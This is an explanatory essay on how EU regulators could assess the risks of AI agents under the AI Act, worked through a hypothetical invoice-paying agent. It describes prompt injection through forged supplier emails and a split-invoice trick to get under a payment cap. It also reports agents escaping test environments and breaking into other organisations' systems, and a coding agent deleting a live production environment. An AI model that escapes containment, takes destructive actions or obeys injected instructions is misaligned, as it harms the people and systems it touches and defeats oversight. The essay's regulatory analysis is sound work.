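# How a regulator could assess the risks of AI agents while they keep changing

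## What an AI agent is and who assesses its risks

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other programs. For example, a chatbot can list the trains to Lyon, but an agent with access to a browser and a payment card can also choose one and buy the ticket. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, screen job applications and process invoices. No definition is generally accepted. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

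Because an agent acts, its mistakes can have direct effects, such as taking money out of an account or deleting a file. In the European Union, assessing these risks is partly the job of companies and partly that of public bodies. The main public body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents came into wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents break assumptions behind the Act: that an AI product has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a well-defined role. An agent's model, the software around it and its uses can all change within months, so a regulator has to assess both how dangerous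 the agent is and how long that assessment will remain valid.

### How an agent works

One example of an AI agent is a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, browses the web, updates a stock database and pays invoices under 5,000 euros. Larger invoices go to a member of staff. Company A makes the model, company B makes the agent software, and company C uses the agent to keep its warehouse supplied.

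The agent runs in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI, and the purchasing agent would follow the same cycle:

1. B's software assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model. It contains B's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and C's goal, say to restock printer paper.
2. The model processes the prompt and plans a next step. Its output is either a final message or a tool call, a request to run an outside program. Here it requests a look at the stock database.
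3. B's software runs the request and adds the result, 140 boxes, to the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and produces another request: to open a supplier's email with an invoice for 60 boxes, then to compare prices on the web, then to pay, then to record the delivery as expected.
5. When the model produces a message with no tool call in it, the loop stops and C's staff see a short report.

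An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that last step, according to Bolin. The conversation history goes back into the model each time. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

The model only produces text, and B's software turns some of that text into payments from C's bank account. A check on payments can therefore be built into the software, where it works whatever the model produces, or written into the model's instructions, where it works only as long as the model follows them. IMDA recommends building checks into the software where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

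Everything the agent reads also becomes part of the prompt that guides its next step, so a supplier's email ends up in the same prompt as C's goal. Labels in the prompt give some instructions more weight than others, but the email can still influence the model, and a dishonest supplier can write it to do so. Unintentional errors spread the same way. In an example from IMDA, a model makes up a stock figure, later steps treat it as fact, and the agent orders far too much or too little.

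### The parts that shape the risk

Six parts of the purchasing agent matter for its risk, and they are not all in the same hands.

| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A's language model, which produces the plans and tool calls | A, with each new version |
| Scaffold (the software around the model) | B's loop, standing instructions and built-in checks | B, with each update |
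| Tools | Email, browser, stock database, payment service | B and C, and the firms that run the tools |
| Permissions | Read suppliers' mail, write to the stock database, pay under 5,000 euros | C, within the settings B offers |
| Memory | Stored notes on suppliers, prices and past orders | The agent, as it works |
| Human approval | A member of staff signs off larger invoices | C |

The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that a regulator should assess the whole agent and not just the model. In a review of earlier work, David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks in which agents controlled a real or simulated body. The agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Moving a robot arm is very different from paying invoices, so the result is a reason for a regulator to test B's scaffold, but the study's figures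 can't be carried over to B.

An agent's tools can change without a new release from A or B. Many agents connect to outside programs through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that such a program can change its list of tools during a conversation. The protected area in which Codex confines the agent's commands covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

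Permissions and human approval determine how much damage one error can do. C's limit of 5,000 euros applies to each invoice, so a fraudster whose 20,000-euro invoice would need human approval can send five for 4,000 euros instead, and the agent may pay them all. A daily limit would close this gap, but nobody would find the gap by studying A's model.

An agent's surroundings can change its results even when all its parts stay the same. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office, where it had to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the machine had lost money by the end of the month because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in the same offices. The system then went to the headquarters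 of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. These were single trials, not controlled experiments, but a regulator who had seen only the second office trial would have thought too highly of the system.

### The legal terms

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of the European Commission's help desk for the law, gives a working description in which an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment, and to act on that input in ways that may affect the environment. The purchasing agent meets both conditions. The Commission holds that existing definitions already cover agents, since an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and, with an interface added, forms an AI system.

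*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays significant generality, can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

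A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So A is the provider of a model, B is the provider of a system, and C is a deployer. A company's role depends on what it does, so it can change. If C had commissioned the agent from B and put it into service under its own name, C would also be a provider.

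Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the system, with separate duties for each. Their catalogue of common agents includes one similar to the purchasing agent, which extracts data from invoices, checks them against orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. If it also judges creditworthiness, it falls into the Act's high-risk class, which carries the heaviest duties for systems. Adding one function can therefore change the agent's legal position even if the model stays the same.

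*Risk*, in the Act, means the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition leaves open how to combine the two. Multiplying them is the simplest way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month, that one in 500 is false, and that a false invoice averages 2,000 euros. The expected loss is then

1,000 × 1/500 × 2,000 = 4,000 euros a month.

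If C raises the payment limit to 50,000 euros, the last factor can grow many times over even though A's model and B's software haven't changed. IMDA likewise sorts an agent's features by whether they affect the severity or the probability of harm. For instance, whether an action can be undone affects severity, and the complexity of the task affects probability. Access to outside systems affects both, because it exposes the agent to attack and gives it more to damage.

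*Systemic risk* is narrower. It covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products and users that depend on it. A false invoice that costs C 4,000 euros is a risk, but far from a systemic one. If the same trick worked on every agent that runs on A's model, in thousands of companies at once, the condition that the risk can spread at scale would seem much easier to meet. A regulator would still have to show that the danger comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a tendency to accept forged emails is hardly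 one of those capabilities.

Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who defined AI systems by what they do so that the law wouldn't have to be rewritten for each new design. That seems right, but it settles only whether the Act applies to agents. Official guidance on how to apply it is thin. In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said agents were covered "mainly" by the rules for general-purpose AI systems, while the AI Office was still studying the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The European Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary".

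### Who does the assessing

If Company A's model carries systemic risk, Company A, as the provider, is the first that has to assess and reduce that risk. Most of the detail on how to do this comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that model providers can use to show they meet their duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code calls for tests of the model, scenarios of how harm could come about, estimates of that harm, monitoring after release, and a decision by the provider on whether the risk is acceptable. Independent outside evaluators also take part.

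The AI Office supervises A's model. Its powers to enforce those rules began on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. B's agent software is normally supervised by a national market surveillance authority, the body in each member state that checks products already on sale. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system, with some exceptions, when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. So if A bought B, supervision of the purchasing agent would pass from the national authority to the AI Office, even if the agent stayed the same.

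Other bodies advise or supply tests. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects to advise and support the AI Office, according to the glossary of the Act by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Government testing institutes develop testing methods and try them on models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no authority under EU law, but it maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that researchers use and cite, for example in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). The EU also buys expertise. The consultancy Capgemini is to lead an EU consortium on AI safety and cyber risk assessment, according to Woollacott (2026). The Commission has also put the evaluation of agents out to tender.

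A provider and a regulator assess risk for different purposes. Company A wants to know whether it can release its model. It has the model, the training records and the engineers, but also a commercial interest in the answer being yes. The AI Office wants to know whether A has met its legal duties and whether A's account of the risk is true. It usually starts with less information, but it can demand more and can compare A with its competitors. For example, after the safety incidents of 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

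How far a regulator can go beyond reading what providers send is contentious. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The groups campaign for strict enforcement, so their objection is unsurprising. But the purchasing agent example suggests that verifying A's claims would still leave much unexamined. A cannot foresee every risk that arises once its model runs inside B's scaffold with C's payment permissions. C knows its suppliers and accounts but probably cannot judge the model. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management for agents has to continue beyond the model stage into deployment.

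### The order of an assessment

A regulator's assessment can follow roughly the same sequence as a provider's. The regulator first sets the scope by deciding whether to examine A's model, B's agent or C's use of it, and in which version. The next step is a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm would arise, for example from a forged email to a false invoice to a payment that nobody can recover. Tests then show whether the agent can take those steps and how often it does. Evidence from use, such as payment logs, complaints and incident reports, shows what the tests missed. On that basis the regulator decides whether the risk is acceptable, and on what conditions. The last step is renewal, which the regulator has to prepare for when it makes the decision by naming the changes that would reopen the case: a new model from A, a new tool in B's software, or a higher payment limit at C.

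## What the law lets a regulator demand and examine

To assess the purchasing agent, a regulator would want A's test results, access to A's model, B's software and C's payment records. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can compel A to provide the test results and access to the model if the model carries systemic risk. It has much less power over B and C, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. The AI Office can already enforce the rules for models, but the strictest rules for systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

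### Which models face the strictest rules

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model counts as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model also counts if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

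The second route matters most for agents. The criteria for the decision, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use (point (e)). The European Commission notes that these factors can be decisive, so a model trained with relatively little computing power could face the strictest rules if it worked unusually well as an agent. The criterion fits awkwardly with the law's division between models and systems, because an agent's tools usually belong to B's software, not A's model. B can add a powerful tool at any time, and the criteria don't require the Commission to review A's classification when that happens.

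### What the provider has to do

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four main duties. A has to:

- test the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the model's development, its release or its use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

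Some duties begin before release. A provider has to notify the European Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's help-desk page on the start of enforcement.

Article 55 doesn't mention agents, but the Code of Practice does, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. The Commission's page on agents cites seven passages from the Code's chapter on safety and security.

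| Passage | What it covers | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Possible safeguards where many agents interact, such as ways to identify a model, special communication protocols and incident monitoring | A supplier's software could recognise an agent that runs on A's model |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | The ability to operate autonomously | The agent restocks paper without a person checking each step |
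| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | The ability to plan, forecast or strategise over long periods | The agent plans orders for the next quarter |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | The agent can use email, a browser and a payment service |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | The level of human oversight | Staff approve only the larger invoices |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent |
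| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Tests that match the expected use, for example with a similar scaffold and similar tools | A tests its model inside software like B's |

Only the passage in Appendix 3.2 requires A to do something specific. Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards that A may choose from, and the two lists in Appendix 1.3 name possible sources of risk that A has to consider. None of these passages limits how autonomous a model may be.

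Even the duty on testing is hard to apply, because hundreds of companies like B may build on A's model. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, ask the AI Office to clarify which uses in agents a provider has to foresee, what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for agents, and who is responsible when several agents cause harm by interacting. For instance, C's agent and a supplier's agent could each treat the other's orders as a sign of rising demand and drive up both stock and prices, even though every message between them looks harmless. The Code acknowledges such risks, but according to Gardhouse and Oueslati it gives no guidance on how to reduce them where agents interact.

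### From a request to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers, which it calls a "first tool of choice". The European Commission describes the formal powers as an option if those discussions are not enough. Articles 89 to 93 set out these powers, which become more intrusive step by step.

Under Article 89, the AI Office can monitor whether A follows the rules and, if A has signed the Code, whether it keeps to the Code. B can also complain about A, because the Act gives that right to companies that build on a model. The AI Office has opened a channel for such complaints and a tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete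 risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

Next, the European Commission can use *Article 91* to request the documents that A has to keep and any further information necessary to check A's compliance. Each request has to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request.

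Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model itself if A's answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It first has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The access it can demand goes deep. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its source code, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that A gives its own employees. Three of its provisions are particularly useful for testing agents:

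- The AI Office can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. One run of an agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a slow or heavily restricted connection could make a large test impractical.
- Testers can ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. They could then pause a run before a payment and try several versions of the next step.
- The Commission can require A to switch off logs that record the testing. A would otherwise see the test tasks and could train its next model to pass them.

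However, all this access is to A's model. Article 92 gives the AI Office no right to B's scaffold or C's payment settings, so the office would have to build its own scaffold or obtain B's another way. A result from the office's own scaffold might not hold for B's.

The last step is to order changes. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Incident reports alone are therefore not enough, and the AI Office has to find the staff and time for an evaluation. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures on first evidence of a breach, including keeping a model off the market.

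Fines back up all of these powers. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than 9 billion euros, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 101, a provider that refuses to give the AI Office access to its model risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects its risk assessment.

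### The separate route for systems

B's software falls under the rules for AI systems, but most of the duties in those rules apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The purchasing agent would be high-risk if it were meant to judge creditworthiness, but being able to empty C's bank account doesn't make it so. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and show before sale that the system meets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In most of the listed areas of use, the provider does this check itself.

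The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission. Until then, B mainly has to comply with the Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and with the transparency rules that have applied since August 2026. Those rules require B to tell a supplier who writes to the agent that an AI is replying.

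The amendments that brought the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The AI Office already had powers over AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. The amendments gave it sole authority over those systems and over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

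However, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office's authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If A sold its own purchasing agent to C, the AI Office would supervise A but would not have sole authority over how C used the agent.

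Under the amended European Commission text, authorities could be slow to share information with each other. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In that time, A could release a new model and B could update its software several times, so the investigation might begin with a version that nobody uses any more.

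### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Reports appeared over the following week, which may be why some accounts place the requests in September. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

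These requests covered subjects that matter for agents, though they were not specifically about agents. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

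OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests but doesn't give an exact date. The Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October.

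*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish a breach. Before finding one, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer.

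The AI Office has not publicly gone further than requesting information under Article 91. It has shown that it can make companies answer detailed questions, but not yet that it can test an agent well or that a provider will accept an order to restrict a model.

### Agents that escape during testing

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also raised the question of whether the Act applies to them, because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, the definition of a general-purpose AI model should not cover models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024).

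Lawyers who read the exemption broadly can also point to the structure of the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes it as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He considers it an open question how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A practical argument for this reading is that if every failed experiment could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer risky tests, including some that show them what their agents can do.

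The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this because it expressly includes risks that come from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission while a model is still in development would also make little sense if the Act applied only from release. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission already seems to be acting on this view, since it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about another escape, in May.

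Another argument for applying the Act, weaker than the one from Article 55, is that the last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent that breaks into a real company's servers is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape from a laboratory fits that definition poorly.

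The exemption for activity before release would be hard to invoke if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, but it looks strong if the model was a prototype that the company never released. When asked about OpenAI's agents in September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The company might also release the escaped model or a close successor later. Recital 97 preserves the duty to comply once a model reaches the market, and an escape in testing is then relevant evidence of how carefully the company assessed the model's risks.

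The Commission's position therefore seems strong when it requests information about models that are on the market or headed for it, and weaker when it wants to fine a company for the escape of a model that was never released. The available remedies support this reading, since a company can't recall a model that it hasn't released. An interim measure could keep such a model off the market, but the rules on interim measures come from an implementing regulation, which can't extend the scope of the Act. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on any of this.

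### Staff, contractors and outside evaluators

Whatever the courts decide, testing requires staff. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The 36 staff in its evaluation unit are most of these specialists. More than 30 companies are on the list for information requests, so the office has little more than one specialist per company. This comparison is rough, because only some of these companies have models with systemic risk. But those companies release new models every few months, and a serious test of an agent requires a realistic environment with working tools as well as a list of questions.

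The AI Office also buys help through a tender that includes the evaluation of agents and is worth 9.08 million euros in total. The Commission has appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel for renewable 24-month terms. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence and risk assessment methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Most work in academia and serve in a personal capacity, so they can't replace full-time testers. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations and loss of control.

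The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, choosing them from the panel, through an open call or by public procurement. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably wise, since few people have experience in testing the most advanced agents, and many of them gained it by working for or with the companies that build them. A strict ban would leave the AI Office with evaluators who are more independent but know less about agents, while a lenient approach might let a company's recent contractor judge that company's model.

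The Code of Practice creates a second group of outside evaluators, whom the provider chooses. They need expertise in the risk in question, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. Because so few people are qualified, the second exception could become common for agents. The AI Office would then depend even more on the provider's own tests of agents, for which outside checks would be most useful.

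The AI Office's independence is also limited. According to a presentation the Council of the EU published during the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, the AI Office remains part of the Commission and has the powers of a market surveillance authority, but is not subject to the same independence requirements. The Commission would therefore decide whether to recall a major American model while also handling the EU's trade relations with the United States.

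### Whether the existing law is enough

The Commission believes it has the powers it needs. When asked in September 2026 about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down AI development, a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also considers the legal powers sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run its own evaluations and have dangerous models recalled, but that it needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to do so.

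Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Several of their objections concern the rules for high-risk systems:

- The requirement of accuracy assumes that there is a right answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single result is correct.
- The Act names familiar kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data, but not prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions from someone else. The forged supplier's email is an attack of this kind.
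- The Act requires a way to stop a system, but some actions can't be undone. C can halt the purchasing agent with a button and still be unable to recover a payment it made a second earlier.

These criticisms of the text are convincing, but most of them don't require a new law. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves ask for technical standards that take agents into account and for guidance from the AI Office. The Commission has time to provide both before the high-risk rules start, although the standards are already late.

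Two problems would be harder to solve with guidance. First, many agents are not high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. An ordinary purchasing agent could cause large losses and still face few of the Act's requirements, however good the standards are. Second, the Commission's strongest measures apply to a particular model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, notes that a provider can respond to an order by shutting down that model and using a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problem. Such a condition could carry over from one model to the next, so it suits agents better than a recall.

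### Testing by agreement, and proposals in the United States

Other governments test models without similar legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with developers by agreement. This can give them access before a model's release, and a company may speak more openly to a tester that can't fine it. But the company can limit what the testers see, or withdraw. The AI Office can insist on access, but it hasn't yet shown publicly that it can use it as well as the British institute does.

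Three proposals in the US Congress, including Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would go beyond testing that companies agree to. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. None had become law by early December 2026. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before the release of an advanced model, which the EU's rules for models don't require. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. They could follow an agent through its development, whereas the EU's AI Office has to request access for each evaluation.

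## Choosing what to assess: the model, the system or its use

A regulator with strong powers and enough staff still has to decide what to test. For the purchasing agent, it has three options, and each leaves out something important. It could test A's model, B's system (the model inside B's scaffold, with its tools) or C's use of that system, with C's suppliers, accounts and payment limit.

Testing A's model is the most efficient option, because one result is relevant to every company that builds on the model. Some risks are also easiest to fix in the model itself. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. A can limit this once, more reliably than hundreds of companies like B could with their own filters. But a test of the model would not reveal that C has no daily payment limit.

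A test of B's system would show how forged emails reach the model and whether B's checks stop them. But the testers would have to choose some settings, probably the ones B recommends. Suppose B recommends that staff approve every payment to a new supplier, and C has switched this off because it slowed down orders. The test result would be correct for an agent with that approval step, but C runs the agent without it.

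If the regulator looks only at C's use, it sees real invoices and settings, but a clean record is hard to interpret. Six months without a fraudulent payment could mean that the agent resists forged emails, or that nobody has sent it a convincing one. The regulator also can't tell from C's records whether B's other customers have the same weakness.

A regulator would therefore learn the most by assessing the whole agent as C runs it. This is also the least practical option, because B may have hundreds of customers and there are many companies like B.

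### Whether an agent has a purpose to assess

The AI Act treats AI systems largely as products. Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that product risk assessment presupposes a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity an assessor can estimate. In his view, agents meet none of these conditions.

An assessor uses a product's declared purpose to decide which behaviour to examine. A purpose as broad as "helping users" excludes almost nothing. Any purpose narrow enough to guide an assessment would misdescribe a general agent, because people want one so that it can do whatever they need.

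Misuse is open-ended because an agent can combine actions in ways its developer never listed. Faroldi contrasts this with a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways. The purchasing agent has far fewer abilities than a general agent, but even its permitted actions can cause harm in combination. A dishonest supplier might persuade it to record a delivery that never arrived, then send an invoice for it. The agent would check the invoice against the stock database, find a match and pay.

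Estimates of harm are unstable because the agent's own actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, change the situation in which the next harm could occur. If the purchasing agent pays one forged invoice, the fraudster will probably send more, and an estimate based on last month's rate of forged invoices would then be too low.

Faroldi considers these failures conceptual, so he doesn't think more data or more careful testing would fix them. He extends the argument to the rules for general-purpose models, which don't require a defined purpose but still depend on the provider foreseeing harmful effects. Many of the safeguards in the Code of Practice, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, were designed for systems that give one answer and stop. Each message in the fake delivery example could pass such a filter.

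The argument is convincing about lists of misuses, but it goes too far if it implies that a regulator can't limit the harm from misuses it can't list. A cap of 10,000 euros a day on the agent's payments would limit C's daily loss from payments whichever trick the fraudster used. Caps work well for money but much less well for an agent that can run any code or read confidential files, because there is no obvious quantity to cap.

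The European Commission has partly addressed the missing purpose in draft guidelines from May 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under these guidelines, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar choice for companies that sell agent platforms. These companies can restrict what customers do, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest class of use they can foresee. Either way, the regulator gets a stated purpose to assess, though the agent may still act outside it.

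### Narrow agents and general agents

Faroldi accepts that risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed environments. His examples are a coding agent confined to a sandbox (a closed-off development environment) and a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. For such agents, he defines risk as a property of the agent and its environment together, and offers two ways to measure it.

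One measure is the expected gap between what the agent achieves and what an ideal agent would achieve in the same setting. The assessor has to know what the ideal agent would do, which is realistic for a fixed protocol but hard for negotiations with suppliers. The other measure starts from constraints, such as permitted actions and states to avoid, and adds up the possible violations, weighted by their probability. If each violation also has a cost, the sum is

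risk = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

where p is the probability of a violation and c its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the purchasing agent pays an invoice with no matching order once in 500 invoices, at an average cost of 2,000 euros. Once in 5,000 invoices it pays into a bank account that nobody has confirmed, at an average cost of 4,000 euros. The risk per invoice is then

1/500 × 2,000 + 1/5,000 × 4,000 = 4.80 euros.

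The purchasing agent is only partly narrow. Its purpose is clear and it has only four tools, but anyone can send it an email. The two probabilities therefore depend on how many people attack it and how skilled they are, which a test can't determine in advance. The regulator could still measure how often the agent breaks each constraint under a fixed set of attacks, and use the results to compare agents but not to forecast losses.

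An agent also stays within a narrow scope only if its barriers hold, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from their test environments. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati. A regulator should therefore test whether an agent's barriers hold before relying on any risk figure that assumes they do.

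Faroldi instead proposes governing general agents more like people than like products. The law gives people duties rather than listing their foreseeable misuses, on the assumption that they can understand rules, treat them as reasons to act and answer for violations. Developers would have to build agents that treat legal rules as reasons in themselves, not as something to weigh against gains. Faroldi acknowledges that this is technically demanding.

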